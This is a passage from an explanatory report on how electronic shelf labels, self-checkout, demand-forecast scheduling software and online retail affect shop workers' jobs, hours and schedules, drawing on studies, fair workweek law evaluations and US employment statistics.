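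The labels can cost $400,000 a store, according to Caron. At the wage in the AFL-CIO's calculation, saving Pricer's figure of 5,200 hours a year would be worth about $118,000 annually and cover that cost in about three and a half years, before maintenance. With Vusion's figure of 1,200 hours, the savings would be $27,000 a year, and the labels would take almost 15 years to pay for themselves. If savings are usually near the lower figure, retailers must expect other benefits, such as faster picking, fewer pricing errors or more profitable prices. The labels would then threaten fewer hours than the unions fear, at least in tag changing.

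Stamatopoulos's studies of the labels measure prices, sales, food waste and supply-chain costs, but not the hours of shop staff. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* describes a paper he wrote with Robert Sanders, which also deals with shoppers' prices. Walmart's roll-out would allow a better test because its stores received the labels at different times. Researchers could compare changes in paid hours at stores that had the labels with changes at stores that did not yet have them, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with call-centre agents. They would need Walmart's payroll records, because counts of layoffs miss the jobs that disappear when workers leave and are not replaced.

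## Has self-checkout replaced cashiers?

As with electronic labels, stores can cut the hours that self-checkout saves or move them to other work. The share of American supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6 per cent in 1999 to 38 per cent in 2003, and an industry count cited in *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) puts it at 96 per cent of grocery stores. Where shops offer the machines, more than half of transactions go through them, according to *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* (Broderick, 2026). American retailers still employed about 2.6 million cashiers in 2025, and the evidence suggests that the machines remove much less paid work than their share of transactions implies.

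### From barcodes to shops without tills

Ordinary self-checkouts rely on barcodes and a scale, so they don't need machine learning. The tills at the clothing chain Uniqlo don't need it either. They read a radio tag on each garment, so customers don't have to scan anything.

Some self-checkouts use computer vision, a form of machine learning that recognises objects in camera images, to check that the item in the bag is the one the customer scanned and that nothing is left in the trolley. In *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, Andrews quotes a supermarket manager who described how a customer could weigh shrimp at $10.99 a pound and type in the code for bananas at 79 cents. A camera that recognises shrimp could detect this substitution, which a scale can't.

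Amazon went furthest with Just Walk Out, which uses cameras and sensors to follow shoppers, detect what they pick up or put back, and charge them when they leave. In 2024 *The Information* reported that about 1,000 people in India had reviewed roughly 70 per cent of the system's transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers remotely and said the workers were labelling data, a standard part of developing AI. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) says Amazon admitted passing the work to remote cashiers, which conflicts with that denial. If *The Information* was right, the system had moved much of the cashier's work to India instead of automating it.

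Amazon Go shops used Just Walk Out but still employed people to stock shelves and answer questions. Amazon dropped the system from its grocery stores in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced that it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops and turn some of them into Whole Foods stores. It still sells the system to other businesses, but nearly all the evidence on cashiers' jobs concerns ordinary self-checkout, where customers scan their own items and machine learning plays little or no part.

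### Petrol stations went first

The closest historical parallel is the switch to self-service at American petrol stations. In 1972, 8 per cent of stations let drivers fill their own tanks, and by 1997, 80 per cent did. In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) used census records from 1977 to 1992 that covered about a third of the country's stations in each census year. They compared each station's staff numbers with its full-service and self-service petrol sales, allowing for repair shops, convenience stores and lasting differences between stations.

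A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants for full service but three for self-service, because customers did the work of the fourth. The saving was probably no larger because few pumps took cards in most of those years, so drivers still had to pay a person.

Employment at petrol stations nevertheless rose. Stations grew, stayed open longer, closed their repair shops and opened convenience stores, which changed what their staff did. Basker and colleagues think self-service helped bring about these changes, but some stations might have opened convenience stores without it. Supermarkets already sell groceries, so they have less room to expand in this way, although some former cashiers now pick online orders.

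### What shops did with their cashiers

Supermarkets also have to pay somebody to watch the machines. If a shopper takes twice as long as a cashier to scan and pay, four machines serve as many people as two staffed tills. With one attendant watching all four, the shop needs one worker instead of two. In a quiet hour, when one cashier could have served everybody, the shop still needs the attendant and so saves no labour.

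Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, followed 20 shops in a Korean office-supplies chain from January 2021 to May 2023. Three of the shops installed self-checkouts, at different times. Compared with the other shops, these three had about 15 per cent fewer sales at their staffed tills afterwards. The average sale at those tills grew by about 7 per cent, probably because customers with only a few items had moved to the machines.

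Kim and colleagues say that cashier numbers stayed stable, but their main results show a fall of about 4 per cent. When they matched observations from the adopting shops one-to-one with similar ones from other shops, the fall disappeared. With looser matching, it was about 3 per cent. The shops averaged 2.6 cashiers a day, so a 4 per cent fall across three shops is about a third of one person, which a single resignation could explain. The researchers also counted the people who worked at the tills each day, not their hours, so they would miss shorter shifts.

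Small shops may have to keep their cashiers, because a shop with two can't easily do without one when a sixth of its sales move to a machine. A supermarket with twelve cashiers can open fewer tills, so the Korean results probably understate what a large store could save.

Andrews studied supermarkets, but with a weaker design. He looked at American employment figures and interviewed the local union president and 15 managers at seven stores of one north-eastern chain. Grocery store employment fell in the early 2000s as self-checkout spread, but there was also a recession, and the jobs later came back. Andrews concludes that the figures give little sign of machines replacing staff. But an industry can employ more people by opening new stores even if each store needs fewer cashiers, so industry totals can't show whether self-checkout replaced cashiers.

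According to his interviews, the union contract barred the chain from laying off existing staff because of the machines, and head office wanted no more than about 17 or 18 per cent of business to go through them. One manager said she had scheduled at least as many hours as before. Another, Barry, said head office had told stores to save labour by being slower to replace cashiers who left. When a cashier who worked 20 hours a week left, the store saved those hours without cutting a colleague's 35. Barry said this "didn't hurt anybody", but someone looking for a job would have filled the vacancy.

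The manager of a convenience store on a military base told Moradi and colleagues that he had asked for a replacement when one of his three employees retired. The company instead installed a self-checkout, which his general manager jokingly called his "third employee."

### A harder job for the same pay

Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout "pseudo-automation" because it shifts tasks to unpaid customers instead of automating the tasks. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states about how the machines had changed their work. A cashier at a staffed till serves one person at a time and follows a routine, but at self-checkout she watches several people at once and usually speaks to them only when something has gone wrong. Work at the staffed tills also gets harder, because customers with full trolleys still go there.

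Attendants also have to police customers. According to the interviews, some avoided confrontation by blaming the machine for a problem that the customer might have caused, while others offered extra help as an excuse to stand close and watch. Some attendants enjoyed the breaks between rushes or found the work less tiring than lifting and bagging, but others were bored.

The first ten interviewees came through a workers' rights group and an online forum called "retailhell", so they may have been unusually unhappy. The researchers recruited the other twelve through Facebook advertisements and noticed no meaningful difference between the groups. But 20 of the 22 still worked as cashiers, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who had lost their jobs.

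In Autor and Thompson's theory, harder work raises pay only if fewer people can do it. Managers told Andrews that an experienced cashier could learn to run the self-checkout area in about an hour. Employers therefore have little reason to pay attendants more, however stressful the work is.

Too few staff can make self-checkout more stressful for workers. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (2024) is a report from Harvard's Shift Project based on a survey of nearly 15,000 workers at large American shops and restaurant chains. Among those with self-checkout at work, 29 per cent said there were always too few staff to get the work done, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Workers with self-checkout were also 14 per cent more likely to say that customers rarely or never respected them, and 12 per cent more likely to say that customers often bullied them.

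The survey can't establish the report's conclusion that self-checkout often leads to understaffing, because a store that struggles to find cashiers has a good reason to buy machines. Some of the gap in understaffing between stores with and without self-checkout may also come from comparing supermarkets with quieter workplaces. In the survey, 58 per cent of grocery workers had self-checkout at their store, compared with 5 per cent of clothing shop workers, and the report doesn't list the type of shop among the differences it adjusts for.

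### Cashiers who only scan

At one supermarket group in Singapore, cashiers kept scanning and packing, but customers paid at a separate machine. The group introduced this format in 2015, partly to attract local people to the job after the government had restricted the hiring of foreign workers.

Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, studied four stores where cashiers took payment at some checkouts but not at others. Managers moved cashiers between the two kinds from day to day, so the researchers could compare each cashier's speed at both. The data covered 38 cashiers and more than 152,000 transactions over 38 days. Cashiers scanned 10.9 per cent faster when they didn't have to take payment, and the slower cashiers improved most.

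Gong and Png attribute the improvement to sparing cashiers the mental effort of switching between tasks. At ordinary tills, cashiers who scanned faster took longer over the payment, as if both tasks drew on the same limited attention. Baskets at the two kinds of checkout were similar in size and value, which makes it less likely that differences between customers explain the result.

Each scan-only counter served about 21 per cent more customers an hour, so the same number of customers would need about 17 per cent fewer counter hours. In these stores, cashiers who weren't needed at a counter packed bags or filled shelves. Working at a scan-only counter is easier on cashiers than supervising self-checkouts, but the format could still reduce the number of cashiers a store needs. It also removes what Gong and Png regard as the more skilled part of the job. That makes the job easier to get into,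 which suited a chain short of staff but could hold down pay.

### Why some chains have removed machines

Dollar General removed self-checkout from 12,000 stores in 2024, and around the same time Target limited its machines to customers with ten items or fewer, according to TechSpot. The British supermarket chain Booths had already removed its machines from all but its busiest shops after customers complained.

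Theft is a large part of the reason. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, reports estimated losses of 3.5 to 4 per cent at self-checkout, compared with under 1 per cent at staffed tills. In the earlier example of a basket that takes a cashier two minutes, self-checkout saved the store 23 cents. If the basket holds $40 of goods, an extra loss of 2.5 per cent costs $1, over four times the saving. The estimates may be too high, and chains that keep their machines presumably lose less or save more labour. But even a much smaller rise in theft could cancel the saving.

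Mistakes at self-checkout also affect automated ordering. If a customer scans one flavour of yoghurt four times but takes four different ones, the store's stock record is wrong for all four. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that such errors make it harder to track and replenish stock. A stock clerk then has to count the shelf, which offsets part of the labour saved at the till.

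The machines also require a lot of help from staff. Retail analysts found in 2006 that customers needed help one in every three times they used them, and a manager told Andrews that about one machine a day broke down in her store. When several customers need the only attendant at once, they all wait, and the machines no longer shorten the queue. Staffing laws can add to the cost. Donegan (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Coffee* that stores in Long Beach, California, have closed self-checkout lanes since the city set minimum staffing levels.

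In a 2026 survey of 340 retailers by Toast, which sells checkout systems, 36 per cent planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points from 2025. Gallino expects the machines to stay because they let a store cut labour and cope with busy periods. Better cameras could make them more profitable by reducing theft. A chain might then install more machines or ask each attendant to watch more of them, and either would reduce cashiers' hours.

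### Is self-checkout a so-so technology?

The economist Daniel Hamermesh defends self-checkout in IZA World of Labor's *Self-checkout and Neo-Luddism* (2019). He argues that competition forces retailers to pass their savings on as lower prices, which raises sales and restores some of the lost work. Customers may scan more slowly than cashiers, but avoiding a queue can save them more time than they lose. He reasons that if self-checkout saved customers no time overall, they would stop using it and it would disappear.

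Soetevent and Bruzikas (2017), in *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices*, followed prices at nearly 3,000 Dutch petrol stations between 2005 and 2011, when many became completely unstaffed. Prices fell by 1.0 to 2.1 per cent in the week of the change and stayed lower. Earlier research by Basker, which they cite, found that barcode scanners lowered American grocery prices by at least 1.4 per cent.

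So retailers sometimes pass their savings on to customers. But an unstaffed petrol station has removed its whole sales staff, and drivers can compare prices from the road. Self-checkout removes only part of the work at the tills and increases theft. In the earlier worked example, a machine that cut a supermarket's staff hours by a tenth lowered prices by only 0.36 per cent. Even if Hamermesh is right that customers receive the savings, self-checkout could still be a so-so technology, because that depends on how large the savings are, not on who receives them.

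His argument about time is stronger, but it assumes that customers have a choice. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports that, according to Canadian unions, some companies deliberately understaff their cashier tills to push people towards the machines. Where that happens, heavy use of self-checkout doesn't show that customers prefer it. Rebecca Taylor, an economist who has studied which products people take to each kind of till, told the University of Illinois that shoppers prefer self-checkout for some purchases but a cashier for fresh produce, flowers and heavy bags of dog food. She concludes that replacing every staffed till would not make customers better off.

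Sales per employee can overstate how productive self-checkout is because it leaves out the work customers do. Basker and colleagues estimated that ignoring the work of drivers who pumped their own petrol overstated output per worker at stations without shops or repair services by 7.5 per cent in 1977 and, as self-service spread, by 20 per cent in 1992.

Self-checkout fits the description of so-so technology in most supermarkets. It reduces the need for cashiers but saves the store little, and it shifts most of the scanning to customers. It fits less well in a busy shop where people buy a sandwich and a drink. Customers there have little to scan and the machines can shorten a long queue, so the time customers save may be worth more than the wages the shop saves.

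## How do demand forecasts change workers' hours and schedules?

Most chains still employ some cashiers and have to decide when each one works. Scheduling software bases much of that decision on a forecast of how many customers will come, just as ordering software relies on a forecast of sales. Shops have good reason to keep staffing close to the forecast, because they can't save a cashier's idle hour for tomorrow as they can an unsold tin of beans.

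### From customers to shifts

Suppose a small supermarket is open from 10 am to 8 pm and, as in the earlier scheduling example, one cashier can serve 30 customers an hour. The software rounds up to a whole number of cashiers. The last column shows the same calculation for a day with a quarter fewer customers.

| Hour starting | Forecast customers | Cashiers needed | Cashiers needed on a slow day |
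|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 am | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Noon | 80 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 pm | 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 pm | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 pm | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 pm | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 pm | 120 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 pm | 85 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 pm | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 610 | 24 hours | 18 hours |

Ignoring breaks, five shifts cover a normal day with no spare hours: 10 to 2, 11 to 6, noon to 7, 4 to 7 and 5 to 8. They total 24 hours. If everyone worked eight hours, the shop would need four people to cover the five o'clock peak and would pay for 32 hours. At $16 an hour, the shorter shifts save $128 a day. This may be one reason full-time work has become rarer among cashiers. IWPR found that the share of women cashiers working full time fell from 54 per cent in 2000 to 39 per cent in 2014–16, although the weak job market after 2008 could also explain some of the decline.

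*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how large chains usually set workers' hours. The finance department at head office takes a shop's sales or customer numbers from the same week a year earlier and adjusts them for the weather and recent trends. The company converts the result into a budget of labour hours, gives full-time staff their hours first and divides the rest among part-timers according to when they can work. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the shop needs, so the software spreads a small number of hours across many people.

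Newer products use machine learning to forecast demand. Logile, which sells one of these products, advertises AI forecasts that feed directly into staffing and scheduling. It criticises older systems that can't predict the workload for each 15-minute interval.

### Who pays for a slow day

Suppose a forecast of heavy rain reduces the number of customers a shop expects the next day by a quarter, so it needs 18 hours of work instead of 24. It can cancel the 11 am to 6 pm shift and keep the morning cashier an hour longer, until 3 pm. At $16 an hour, the shop saves $96, while one cashier loses $112 and another earns $16 for an hour she hadn't planned to work.

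If the shop had kept the original schedule, it would have paid $96 for time it didn't need. It loses sales because of the rain either way, but when it matches hours to demand, a cashier loses that $96 in pay. A chain can offset a slow day in one town with a busy day in another, but a cashier with one job has no other income to offset the loss, and at a day's notice she may not find other work or get her money back for childcare.

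### What unstable schedules do to workers

Schneider and Harknett (2018) surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the largest American retail and food-service companies in 2016 and 2017 for *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*. According to the Shift Project, which they run, about two-thirds had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and a third had less than one week's. Half had recently worked a "clopening", closing the shop at night and opening it the next morning.

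Workers' hours varied by an average of 32 per cent between their longest and shortest weeks in a month. For a cashier earning $16 an hour, a 32 per cent drop from a 25-hour week would reduce weekly pay from $400 to $272. Schneider and Harknett found that household income varied from week to week for only a third of workers with the most stable schedules, but for a larger share of other workers.

Workers who had recently had a shift cancelled were worse off on all three measures of well-being. Among them, 64 per cent reported psychological distress, compared with less than half of other workers. Some 82 per cent reported poor or fair sleep, compared with 72 per cent of other workers, and 43 per cent were "not too happy", compared with 26 per cent. These figures are adjusted for age, wages, household income, usual hours and several other characteristics. Money problems explained part of the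 link between schedules and well-being, but conflict between work and the rest of life explained much more.

The survey can't prove that the schedules caused the distress, because a manager might give the worst shifts to someone who is already struggling. But workers do seem willing to accept lower pay for advance notice of their schedules. Schneider and Harknett cite an experiment in which people would accept a 20 per cent pay cut, such as from $16 to $12.80, for a job with a week's notice.

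Schedules have improved little since then. The Shift Project (2022) found little change between 2017 and 2021 among about 110,000 workers. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports that in surveys from 2023 to 2025, 59 per cent of workers still had less than two weeks' notice and 15 per cent had had a shift cancelled in the past month. The later surveys also cover logistics and hotels, so the comparison is rough. Still, if better forecasts had made shop schedules much steadier, the surveys should show some sign of it by now.

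### How much of the instability comes from software?

Williams and colleagues studied records from the clothing chain Gap and found that changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in a shop's paid hours. A study of another retailer found the same percentage.

Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to add 100 to 150 hours of work on four days' notice because senior executives were visiting, and a third manager spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never happened. Changes to promotions also forced managers to rewrite schedules they had already published, because staff had to move displays and mark down prices.

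Turnover also disrupts schedules. A manager quoted in Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* entered "new hire" in the schedule instead of a name, hoping to find someone before that week. *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* (Farkas, 2025) finds that unpredictable schedules are widespread at small restaurants and shops, which are less likely than large chains to use AI. Schedules can evidently be unstable even when managers don't use elaborate forecasts.

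Gap's scheduling software made regular shifts harder to arrange because it treated workers as interchangeable and didn't let managers copy one week's schedule into the next. Managers had to override it to keep shifts regular. But people at Gap had chosen the goals. If a store exceeded its budget of hours, the company sent the whole district an email with that store highlighted in red.

No study has cleanly separated the effect of software from that of management. The 30 per cent figure concerns a shop's total weekly hours and gives little information about which days each person worked, so it isn't a measure of the software's share of the effect. It seems most likely that software makes frequent schedule changes easy, while management decides how many of them workers have to put up with.

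### The Gap experiment

Williams and colleagues tested whether Gap could make schedules steadier without losing money. From November 2015 to August 2016, they studied 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen changed how they scheduled workers, and nine served as a comparison. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random. The other three had helped develop the changes and kept using them.

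All 28 stores had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, which the company could cancel a few hours before they started. The 19 stores also tried to do five more things:

- start and end shifts at standard times
- give each person similar days and times from week to week
- offer a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week
- let staff swap shifts through an app
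- add staff at times when the data suggested this would raise sales (13 of the stores received these extra hours).

The 2018 report put the increase in median sales at 7 per cent. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, puts it at 3.3 per cent and reports a 1.8 per cent fall in hours worked, so sales per hour rose by 5.1 per cent. The journal figures are probably more reliable, and even 3.3 per cent is a large increase for changes that needed only about $31,200 of extra staffing. But the researchers didn't count the time managers spent on the changes, and they measured revenue, not profit.

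Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the higher productivity to more effort and less lateness. Experienced staff also became less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change. Because the stores adopted all five changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of steady shifts from that of extra staff at busy times.

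Workers gained less than one might expect from the sales figures. Before the changes, the standard deviation of a worker's weekly hours averaged 71 per cent of her mean hours, or about 10.7 hours for someone who averages 15. For staff with average experience, the changes reduced this variation by only 4 per cent, which is about half an hour in the same example. The core part-timers got their 20 hours, but most people's hours didn't increase. Workers were generally enthusiastic about the changes and found it easier to plan their lives. The Center for WorkLife Law (2019) also reports improvements in their health and well-being.

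### Laws that require notice

San Francisco introduced the first American "fair workweek" law in 2015, and eight other cities and the state of Oregon followed. The laws generally require two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. Most also let workers refuse to close one night and open the next morning, and many make employers offer spare hours to existing staff before hiring.

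Seattle's law requires half pay for hours lost to a late cancellation and an extra hour's pay for a change in a shift's timing. If the supermarket in the rain example belonged to a large Seattle chain, it would owe $56 to the cashier whose shift it cancelled. If the other cashier's longer morning shift counts as a change, the supermarket would owe that cashier $16, and its saving would fall from $96 to $24. The law splits the cost of a slow day between the company and its staff, and makes the company less likely to change the rota.

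Business groups have strongly opposed these laws. One objection is that managers who must pay for late cuts will schedule fewer hours from the start. In the example, a manager could plan for 18 hours every day and accept long queues when it doesn't rain. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* argues that charges for adding shifts have the opposite effect, because they encourage managers to schedule more people in advance. It reports that New York's law for fast-food workers had no effect on employment.

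Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, compared workers at large chains in Seattle with workers in other cities before and after Seattle's scheduling law took effect in 2017. The share with at least two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 11 percentage points, as did the share who slept well. The share who had trouble affording basics such as food or housing fell by 10 points, but psychological distress did not change. The sleep result looks large, because if notice were the only cause, nearly everyone who gained it would have had to go from sleeping badly to sleeping well. Other parts of the law may have helped, or the estimate may be too high.

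Almost half of Seattle's covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. An earlier evaluation, *Evaluating the Impacts of the Seattle Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2020), found that the share of workers who received pay for schedule changes had more than doubled, but had risen by only about 7 percentage points, to at most about 14 per cent. Many employers were probably ignoring the law.

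*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) is the largest evaluation of these laws. It covers Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago, and uses surveys of more than 87,000 workers. The laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 13 percentage points, from 45 per cent, and reduced the share working "clopenings" (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning) by 8 points. There was no measurable drop in cancelled or on-call shifts. The share with two weeks' notice rose by about 25 points in New York, which has imposed the largest penalties, but by only about 5 in Philadelphia.

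Schneider and colleagues found no clear effect on hours, wages or benefits. Their central estimate is a loss of 0.4 hours a week, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.8 hours to a gain of about 1 hour. At $16 an hour, losing 1.8 hours means losing about $29 a week, so the survey can't rule out a loss that a part-timer would notice.

*The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* used company records from seven retail chains in Los Angeles and found no sign that the city's law reduced hours, hiring or opening times. The share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9 to 34.8 per cent, but start times and weekly hours did not become steadier. Even with two weeks' notice, a worker whose weekly hours fell from 25 to 17 could still lose eight hours' pay.

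Schneider and Harknett's review, which also covers their own work, describes two studies that are less favourable to the laws. Yelowitz (2022) estimated that four laws raised part-time work by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. He had to assume that people worked in the city where they lived and couldn't identify precisely who was covered, so this estimate is weaker than those from company records. Gruber (2026) found no overall loss of jobs or hours in Oregon, but some of her results show men gaining work and women losing it. Managers may have thought men were easier to schedule under the new rules. Since women hold most cashier jobs, other places should check for the same pattern.

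### Monitoring and discipline

Scheduling systems also record when people arrive and leave, and tills record how fast cashiers scan items. Managers can use these records to compare workers, or software can flag someone as late or slow and issue a warning. PYMNTS's *Retail AI Becomes a Bargaining Issue as it Reshapes Store Work* (2026) reports that AI is changing how retail employees are hired, scheduled, monitored and disciplined.

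There is much less research on how AI affects surveillance, autonomy and job security than on how it affects schedules. The Shift Project (2025) summarises a survey in which service workers exposed to AI reported much more surveillance, less autonomy and somewhat more job insecurity than other service workers. AI isn't necessarily the cause, because the employers who buy it may already have watched their staff most closely.

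Equitable Growth (2024) cites a 2022 *New York Times* finding that, across all industries, eight in ten of the largest private employers track the productivity of at least some workers. Monitored workers complained of arbitrary discipline, pressure to work too fast and errors by automated systems. For example, a cashier might get a low scanning score on a day when she served several customers who needed help.

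Surveys may miss monitoring that workers don't know about. Union members reported more automated management than other workers, but Equitable Growth (2026) noted that they might just be more aware of it, because some union contracts require employers to disclose it. For *Workers in Transition*, Andrejevic and Podkalicka (2025) interviewed Australian retail workers, partly because few studies of automation draw on workers' own experience. None of this research measures how many shop workers have lost shifts or jobs because of an automated warning.

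### Can forecasting make schedules steadier?

A more accurate forecast two weeks ahead can, in principle, give a manager fewer reasons to change the rota later. But if the software schedules staff to follow demand, weekly hours will still vary when demand does, even if the forecast is perfect. For steadier hours, the chain has to give the software another goal, such as keeping each person's hours within a narrow range, or include the cost of schedule changes in its calculation.

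Those costs can be substantial. *New research shows unpredictable work schedules impact restaurant revenue* (2021) describes a study by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou of 1.5 million transactions at 25 restaurants. When managers asked servers without notice to stay past the end of their shifts, bills at the servers' tables fell by an average of 4.4 per cent. In the rain example, the new rota changes two people's shifts to save $96. If each change cost the shop $50 in poorer service and higher turnover, the shop would be $4 worse off with the new rota.

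The Gap experiment is the best evidence that a retailer can have both steadier schedules and higher sales, but it isn't evidence that forecasting software produces them. Managers usually overrode part or all of the software's schedule to make shifts more regular. An app helped them do this by letting staff trade shifts, but it did no forecasting.

Scheduling records could help retail chains estimate how much unstable schedules cost them. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that the reasons people leave differ from shop to shop. Short rests between shifts may matter most at one shop, and refused requests for time off at another. A chain could build the costs of these practices into its scheduling software, but nobody seems to have tested that in a randomised trial.

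## Has machine learning reduced retail employment overall?

National employment figures include jobs lost at a company's rivals, which trials inside that company don't count. American retail has slightly fewer jobs and considerably fewer paid hours than in 2017. The decline is far smaller than some forecasters expected, and much of it came before ChatGPT was released.

### Predictions and what happened

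The best-known forecast is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, from 2013. Machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, and Frey and Osborne used those judgements in a model to score 702 occupations. By this measure, 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk, meaning they had at least a 70 per cent probability of being automated. Frey and Osborne set no firm date and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs.

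*Nearly Half of All Retail Jobs Could Be Lost to Automation* (Morris, 2017) reported that Cornerstone Capital Group, an investment firm, estimated that 6 million to 7.5 million of America's 16 million retail jobs were vulnerable to automation within ten years. Morris also pointed out that earlier predictions about self-checkout had fallen short.

Retail lost about 496,000 jobs, or 3 per cent, between 2017 and 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Retail Trade* (2026), which includes self-employed people. That is about a twelfth of Cornerstone's lower figure, though Cornerstone's ten-year period does not end until May 2027. Retail had 1.8 per cent more jobs in 2025 than in 2013, when Frey and Osborne published their forecast. The bureau's monthly series, *All Employees, Retail Trade* (2026), which leaves out the self-employed, stood at 15.48 million in November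 2026, almost the same as in July.

Retail has still shrunk compared with the rest of the economy. Total American employment grew by 10.9 per cent between 2015 and 2025, while retail jobs fell by 1.9 per cent. If retail had kept pace, it would have had about 2.1 million more jobs in 2025. Software may account for some of that gap, but so may online shopping and the growth of health care, which employs more people as the population ages.

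The table compares Frey and Osborne's scores with what happened to the three largest shop-floor occupations. The occupation figures include people who work outside retail. The projections come from the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* and, for stockers, from the older *Fastest Growing Occupations*.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Jobs in May 2013 | Jobs in May 2025 | Official projection |
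|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 million | 3.1 million | 6.5% fewer in 2035 than in 2025 |
| Retail salespersons | 92% | 4.5 million | 3.9 million | 0.3% fewer in 2035 than in 2025 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 64% | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 235,000 more in 2034 than in 2024 |

Salespeople lost a larger share of their jobs than cashiers did, although stores installed many self-checkouts and few machines did salespeople's work. Online shopping is a more likely explanation than automation, because it moves sales out of stores. It also helps explain the growth in stockers and order fillers, many of whom pick online orders.

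In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's automation-risk scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. Jobs fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones. But the high-risk group leaves out cashiers and retail salespersons, because the study used only occupations that also appeared on lists of the jobs most and least suited to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The average also seems to give every occupation equal weight. Employment of fashion and other models, one of the 36 high-risk occupations, rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6 per cent.

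### Hours have fallen more than jobs

Retailers can cut hours without cutting jobs. In 2025 the hours worked in American retail were 7.5 per cent below their 2017 level, according to the bureau's *Hours Worked for Retail Trade* (2026). The number of jobs fell by only 3 per cent, so the average job had almost 5 per cent fewer hours. That cut would lower the weekly pay of someone working 30 hours at $16 an hour by about $23. Part of the fall in average hours, though, may come from full-time jobs disappearing while part-time ones remain.

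Retail output per hour was 32 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2017, according to the bureau's *Labor Productivity for Retail Trade* (2025). Since hours worked fell by 7 per cent, total output rose by roughly 23 per cent.

Machine learning may have contributed, but the timing doesn't suggest that generative AI did. Output per hour had already risen by 26 per cent by 2021, after the pandemic pushed many shoppers online, and was at about the same level in 2023. It then grew by 4.6 per cent in 2024. The bureau (2026) reports that output rose by 2.5 per cent and hours fell by 0.4 per cent in 2025, which implies that output per hour grew by about 2.9 per cent, compared with an average of 3.2 per cent a year since 1987.

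Retailers have been selling more per hour of work for nearly forty years, helped by barcodes, larger stores and better logistics. Forecasting software predates ChatGPT, so it could account for part of the gain between 2017 and 2021. But national productivity figures can't separate its effect from that of customers ordering online instead of asking a salesperson.

### What official forecasters expect

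The bureau expects retail to lose 27,500 jobs between 2025 and 2035, or 0.2 per cent, while total employment grows by 3.5 per cent. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) attributes the retail losses to online shopping. It mentions AI as a cause of job losses in sales occupations, which it expects to shrink by 1.4 per cent across all industries. It also projects 5.3 per cent fewer customer service representatives, 7.6 per cent fewer shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, and 3.7 per cent fewer supervisors of retail sales staff.

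A year earlier, the bureau (2025) had expected retail to shrink by 1.2 per cent and lose more jobs than any other sector, partly because of automation. So its outlook for retail improved during a year in which AI became much more capable. An older projection, in *Retail trade and cashiers, projected employment levels in target year*, put retail employment at 14.27 million in 2030. Employment would have to fall by about 1.2 million in four years to match that.

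The older projection for cashiers, 3.04 million in 2030, looks much more accurate. The bureau counted 3.11 million in 2025 and expects the occupation to lose about 20,000 jobs a year, which would leave roughly 3 million in 2030. Forecasters seem to have predicted the number of cashiers fairly well but underestimated how many other workers shops would need.

These projections would give little warning of a sudden change. The bureau is conservative about adjusting for new technology, and does so when, for example, there is convincing evidence of a long-term shift. If language models or robots started to replace shop staff quickly in 2027, the bureau would probably adjust its projections only afterwards.

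### What online retail does to nearby shops

The most direct evidence on lost shop work concerns online retail. In *Creative Destruction?*, a 2022 working paper, Sudheer Chava, Alexander Oettl, Manpreet Singh and Linghang Zeng studied payroll records for 2.6 million American retail workers. A major online retailer had opened its fulfilment centres, the warehouses that pack customers' orders, in different places at different times, which let the researchers compare areas with and without a new centre. After a centre opened, the income of retail workers in nearby counties fell by 2.4 per cent relative to that of retail workers elsewhere. Nearby shops also lost sales and staff, and more of them closed.

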